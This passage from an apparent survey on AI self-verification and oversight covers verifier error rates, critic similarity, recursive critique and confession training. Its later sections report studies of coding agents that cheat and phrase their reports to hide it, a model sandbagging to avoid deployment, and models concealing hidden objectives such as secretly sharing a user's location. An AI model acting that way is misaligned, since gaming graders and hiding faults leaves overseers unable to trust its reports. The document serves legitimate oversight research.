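
How far an overseer should trust an accepted answer depends on three numbers. If $\pi$ is the share of the generator's answers that are correct, $t$ the verifier's true positive rate and $n$ its true negative rate, then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)(1-n)}$$

Suppose 80 of every 100 answers are correct, and the verifier has a true positive rate of 0.95 and a true negative rate of 0.50. It accepts 76 of the correct answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so 76 of the 86 accepted answers, or 88%, are correct. An overseer who trusted every answer would be right 80% of the time.

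A second check can help only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the first. The table assumes that both checks have the same two rates and that the overseer trusts an answer only if both accept it. "Half shared" means that the second check repeats the first verdict half of the time and is made independently otherwise.

| Checks | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Chance that an accepted answer is correct |
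|---|---|---|---|
| One | 76 | 10 | 88% |
| Two, all errors shared | 76 | 10 | 88% |
| Two, half shared | 74.1 | 7.5 | 91% |
| Two, independent | 72.2 | 5 | 94% |

Better training can help as much as an independent second check. Jiang and colleagues measured rates of 0.94 and 0.76 for their jointly trained 7B model on its own answers, and at those rates a single check would also bring the figure to 94%.

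The verifier's rejections can also help an overseer decide which answers to review. In the example, the verifier rejects 14 answers, of which 10 are wrong. An overseer with time to review only 14 answers would find 10 errors by reviewing those, compared with about three by choosing answers at random. This is probably the best practical argument for self-verification, because nobody has to believe the verifier, which only has to select answers for review better than chance. The overseer would still miss the other 10 errors, which are among the accepted answers.

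The same verifier is much less useful on hard problems. If only 20 of 100 answers are correct, it accepts 19 of those and 40 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is correct only 32% of the time. The verifier also adds little when the generator is very good. Suppose 95 of 100 answers are correct, and the remaining errors are so convincing that the true negative rate drops to 0.17, the lowest figure that Zhou and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-72B. An accepted answer is then correct 96% of the time, compared with 95% without a verifier. Only about 15% of rejected answers are wrong, so an overseer who investigates seven rejections can expect to find about one error, and may soon stop investigating.

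### Similar models make similar mistakes

Since models tend to accept their own errors, an overseer might ask a different model for the second check. How much this helps depends on how similar the models are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

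$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question when each picks an option according to its own probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. For example, if two models each get 70% of ten-option questions right, by chance they will both be right 49% of the time and choose the same wrong option 1% of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.50. If they actually agree on 65% of questions, $\kappa_p$ is 0.15/0.50 = 0.3. A $\kappa_p$ of zero means the models agree no more often than expected by chance.

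Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether free-text answers by 39 models were correct, without showing them the reference answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more like itself. Some of this is legitimate, because good judges resemble other good models, but after adjusting for the accuracy of the model being judged, similarity and score were still correlated for all nine judges, at between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct and 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

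Similarity between models also matters when one supplies labels to train another. In 180 training runs, larger models learned more from smaller models' labels on tasks where the two made different mistakes.

Goel and colleagues grouped 130 open models by accuracy, compared each model with those from other developers in the same group, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. This finding has the greatest consequences for oversight because, if that trend continues, a critic from another company will become less and less independent just as people come to depend more on AI critics. The study could not show that similarity *causes* lenient judgement, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also changing its abilities. It also measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and the models are now almost two years old.

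There is still an argument for having the same model write the critique. Saunders and colleagues chose joint training so that the critic would be exactly as capable as the generator and would recognise any mistake the generator could. A weaker critic might not understand the answer. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, add that a model reviewing its own answer can draw on the internal computations that produced it, including any it never put into words. They had not yet tested whether this makes a model's reports on its own work more accurate than its reports on another model's work.

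These advantages matter most when the generator has taken a shortcut or made a slip that it could recognise, and least for errors that the generator and the critic share. An overseer who can run two checks might therefore use the model itself for one and a program, a person or a dissimilar model for the other.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Most training for verification rewards only the verdict. Suppose a model reviews answer B in the notebook problem and writes, "The first step should be 4 × 2 = 8, because each notebook costs 2 dollars. Incorrect." The verdict is right and earns the full reward, but the explanation is false, since each notebook costs 3 dollars and the error is that the answer leaves out the pen. An overseer who followed the critique would change a correct step.

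*Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough estimate of how often critiques with the right verdict have faulty content. A 7-billion-parameter model compared solutions with reference solutions and wrote critiques, and the researchers kept only the critiques with the right verdict. People then checked a random sample of 30 from each of two training sets and found that 80.0% and 76.7% were sound, so roughly one in five had faulty content. The samples are small, and this critic could see the reference solution, which an ordinary self-critic cannot.

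The example critique in Yang and colleagues' paper shows how such faults can go unnoticed. In the problem, 16 teams must play as few games as possible so that, among any three teams, at least two have met. The critique correctly rejects the proposed answer of 65 and gives the right one, 56. But an earlier step gets the condition backwards, ruling out any three teams that have all played each other instead of any three among which no two have played each other. A reader who checked only the verdict and the final number would miss this mistake.

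Imperfect critiques can still produce a useful verifier. Yang and colleagues trained one on such critiques and then rewarded it for correct verdicts. They used it to decide when a separate solver, built from the same base model, should decline to answer. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer −1 and declining 0. With the 1.5-billion-parameter models, the average score rose from 11.4 points per 100 problems under a majority vote to 32.7. The verdict alone was enough to decide whether to trust an answer, but an overseer who wants to correct the answer also needs the explanation.

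Rewarding critiques for their usefulness does not solve the problem either. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, trained a critic to help a separate, fixed model revise its answers. They began by rewarding the critic only for the result of the revision:

$$r_{\text{revision}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{the revised answer is correct}]$$

Critics trained this way became too cautious and encouraged the other model to keep its answers, including wrong ones. A variant that gave most of its reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one made the critic demand changes too readily, which spoiled correct answers. Both critics got better at judging one kind of answer, correct or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

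Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, they rewarded the critic only for correct verdicts. In the second, they rewarded it for both verdicts and revisions, and penalized it for moving too far from the stage-one critic. On a mathematics benchmark, a 3-billion-parameter critic trained this way gave the right verdict 82.8% of the time, and 48.6% of answers were correct after revision. The best alternative method reached 69.3% for verdicts and 46.1% for revised answers.

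A critic could still earn both rewards by solving the problem itself and passing on the answer with a mistaken explanation of what had gone wrong. Training a critic to explain errors correctly requires checking the explanation directly, as Shao and colleagues' meta-verification does for proofs.

### Measuring whether a critique names the real fault

Testing explanations requires wrong answers in which experts have marked the error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides such answers in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language. A model had to judge whether each answer was flawed and, if so, describe the error. Another model then compared that description with the expert's. The table gives the best result among the models tested. The verdict score is F1, so it is not directly comparable with the percentages in the next column.

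| Material | Verdict score | Right error named |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.94 | 80% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% |
| Mathematics problems | 0.87 | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 77% |
| Arguments with the right conclusion and a faulty reason | Not tested | 40% |

The best models named the right error in most cases, and on medical questions they did far better than the only clinician tested, who named it 34% of the time. This is encouraging for oversight because it means a professional can learn something new from a model's critique. But models that judged answers well did not always explain the errors well. On the science questions, GPT-4o judged answers about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini but was clearly worse at saying what was wrong with them.

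The last row of the table is closest to an overseer's position. Each item is an argument that correctly classifies a program as working or broken but gives a faulty reason, as a critique might. The best model identified the fault 40% of the time, and human programmers 26%. Both seem to check the reasoning less carefully when the conclusion is right, though some of the difficulty may come from ambiguity, because experts often disagreed about how to describe the fault. Even so, the result casts doubt on the idea that people can easily catch a bad critique when they read it.

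These errors came from people and from various models, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can explain its own mistakes. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

### Critiques of critiques

If judging a critique is easier than writing one, an overseer could leave the first round of criticism to AI and judge the result. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) tested this with 32 graduates and multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. At the first level, a person compares two answers to a question and gives a verdict. At the next level, another person reads the same two answers and two critiques of them, and so on.

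With people in every role, accuracy rose at each level. People who answered alone were right 49% to 72% of the time, depending on the subject, and people who judged two critiques were right 61% to 91% of the time. Much of that improvement comes from the extra work, since the last person builds on the efforts of four others. Wen and colleagues therefore compared judging two critiques with a majority vote among critiques that took the same total effort. On three of the five subjects, the two methods were within about one percentage point of each other. The largest difference was four points, in mathematics, or two to three questions out of 64.

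The experiment more relevant to AI oversight replaced everyone except the final judge with a language model and used questions too hard for most of the participants.

| Questions and model | Model alone | Person alone | Person with the model's answers | Also with its critiques | Also with critiques of its critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.1% | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
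| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 63.3% | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3% | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 65.6% | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People who saw two of the model's answers did better than either they or the model did alone. This is encouraging for oversight because it shows that people can improve on a model that is better at the task than they are. Adding the model's critiques of its own answers raised accuracy in three of four cases, by 1.6 to 7.8 points, and lowered it in the fourth. Another level of critique lowered accuracy in three cases and raised it in one. One question is worth about 1.6 points, so most of these changes are too small to support a firm conclusion. Wen and colleagues regard the approach as promising, but their results support one round of self-critique more strongly than several rounds.

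The choice of questions also favoured the method. Wen and colleagues left out every question that the model always got right or always got wrong, because its answers would not have varied. On the excluded questions that the model always got wrong, the two answers and two critiques might all have contained the same error, leaving the person no disagreement to notice.

### Errors and concealment

Everything so far concerns *error*, where a model fails to report a fault because it hasn't recognised it. In *concealment*, the model produces some sign of recognising the fault, such as a remark in its reasoning, but leaves the fault out of its report. The distinction matters because training on labelled mathematics gives a model no reason to conceal anything. Its verdict doesn't affect the reward for its answer, and it earns an additional reward for admitting a mistake. High accuracy in that setting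 therefore shows that the model can recognise wrong answers, but not whether it will report them when it has a reason to conceal them.

Coding agents illustrate the difference. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of AI agents that cheat on programming tasks, compared the agents' reasoning with what they later told the user. In 34% of the episodes the agent called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating, and in 35% it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. Judges found 259 final reports that disclosed the problem at least in part. But many of these described the special code in neutral terms, such as "compatibility value", and left out that it broke the specification. A user who read such a report would learn something true but would not know that the agent had cheated.

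A critique in plain language is harder to assess than a yes-or-no verdict, which is either right or wrong. Every sentence in a critique can be accurate, and the critique can still leave out the point that matters.

### Confessions under a separate reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model for admitting faults in its answers. After the model answers, it is told to write a *confession*, a report that lists what the answer should have done, assesses whether it did so, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got from cheating and can get more by admitting it.

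Barak and colleagues explain why they expect training to favour honest confessions even though the reward model can be fooled. Suppose a programming task is so hard that a real solution has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training will favour the trick. Suppose also that denying the trick in the confession would fool the grader half of the time. An honest confession is easy to write and easy to confirm, because the model only has to point to the trick. As long as the grader confirms it more than half of the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average than a denial. Like the general case for critiques, this argument depends on a specific fault being easy to check once someone has named it.

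One experiment tested this by using a deliberately weak grader for both answers and confessions. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that was supposed to have 12 words, whether or not it did. As training went on, the grader missed more and more violations of the word count, while the model confessed to them more often, until it admitted nearly all of them.

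OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess bad behaviour and tested it in situations designed to provoke such behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all answers. The share of faults that went unreported must be higher, because not every answer was faulty. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of answers, for example, it would have failed to report 22% of those faults.

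Almost all the missed faults came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not realised that it had made a mistake. Confession training therefore does not reduce shared errors, since a model that has misread its instructions will sincerely report that it followed them. The tests also provide little evidence about deliberate concealment, because they gave the model an incentive to misbehave in its answer but no obvious incentive to lie in the confession.

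In a follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, its confessions changed little. When it had misbehaved, it more often stated outright that it had broken an instruction instead of expressing doubt. Results got worse on a test of *sandbagging* (performing badly on purpose), in which the model learns that scoring above 50% will prevent its deployment. Most of the missed cases were borderline. The model admitted to submitting wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay under the limit. An overseer reading that confession would not learn the model's motive, which is more important than the fault itself.

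Barak and colleagues also note that a confession follows a fixed structure, so it may miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about. A model's written reasoning can reveal such problems. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without reasoning that an overseer can see. This may make confessions more valuable, since in OpenAI's tests they still worked when the model had answered without any written reasoning.

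### Admitting a hidden objective

The best evidence that admitting errors and admitting secrets are connected comes from *Spilling the Beans* by Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each one, the model answers a factual question, correctly or incorrectly, and then truthfully states whether its answer was right. The conversations contain no secrets and no instructions to be honest.

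They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective and strict instructions not to reveal it. In one task, the model had to organise a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. Afterwards, an interrogator asked whether it had any hidden goals. The original model always denied it. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it, and falsely claimed a hidden objective in at most 1% of cases where it had none. When asked for details, the fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of them, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. The fine-tuned model still admitted to hidden goals when the researchers gave it an innocent cover story to use.

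This is a point in favour of joint training, because the fine-tuning data closely resemble verification exercises. The model gives a wrong answer and then learns to call it wrong. If the habit carries over from trivia to secret instructions, it might also carry over from mathematics, although Li, Phuong and Tan did not test that. Their method also differs from ordinary joint training because they trained the model to give the wrong answers as well as to admit them, which a developer would not want in a product.

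The hidden objectives were also unusually easy to report, because the model could still read them in its instructions and had only to repeat them. Li, Phuong and Tan found that it described what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. A goal picked up during training would not be available as text, so the model might be unable to describe it even if it had no tendency to hide it. The wording of the question also mattered. Asking the model whether it had hidden goals exposed nearly every case, but asking whether it was doing something that could cause harm worked much less well, partly because some objectives, such as booking needlessly expensive flights, were not obviously harmful.
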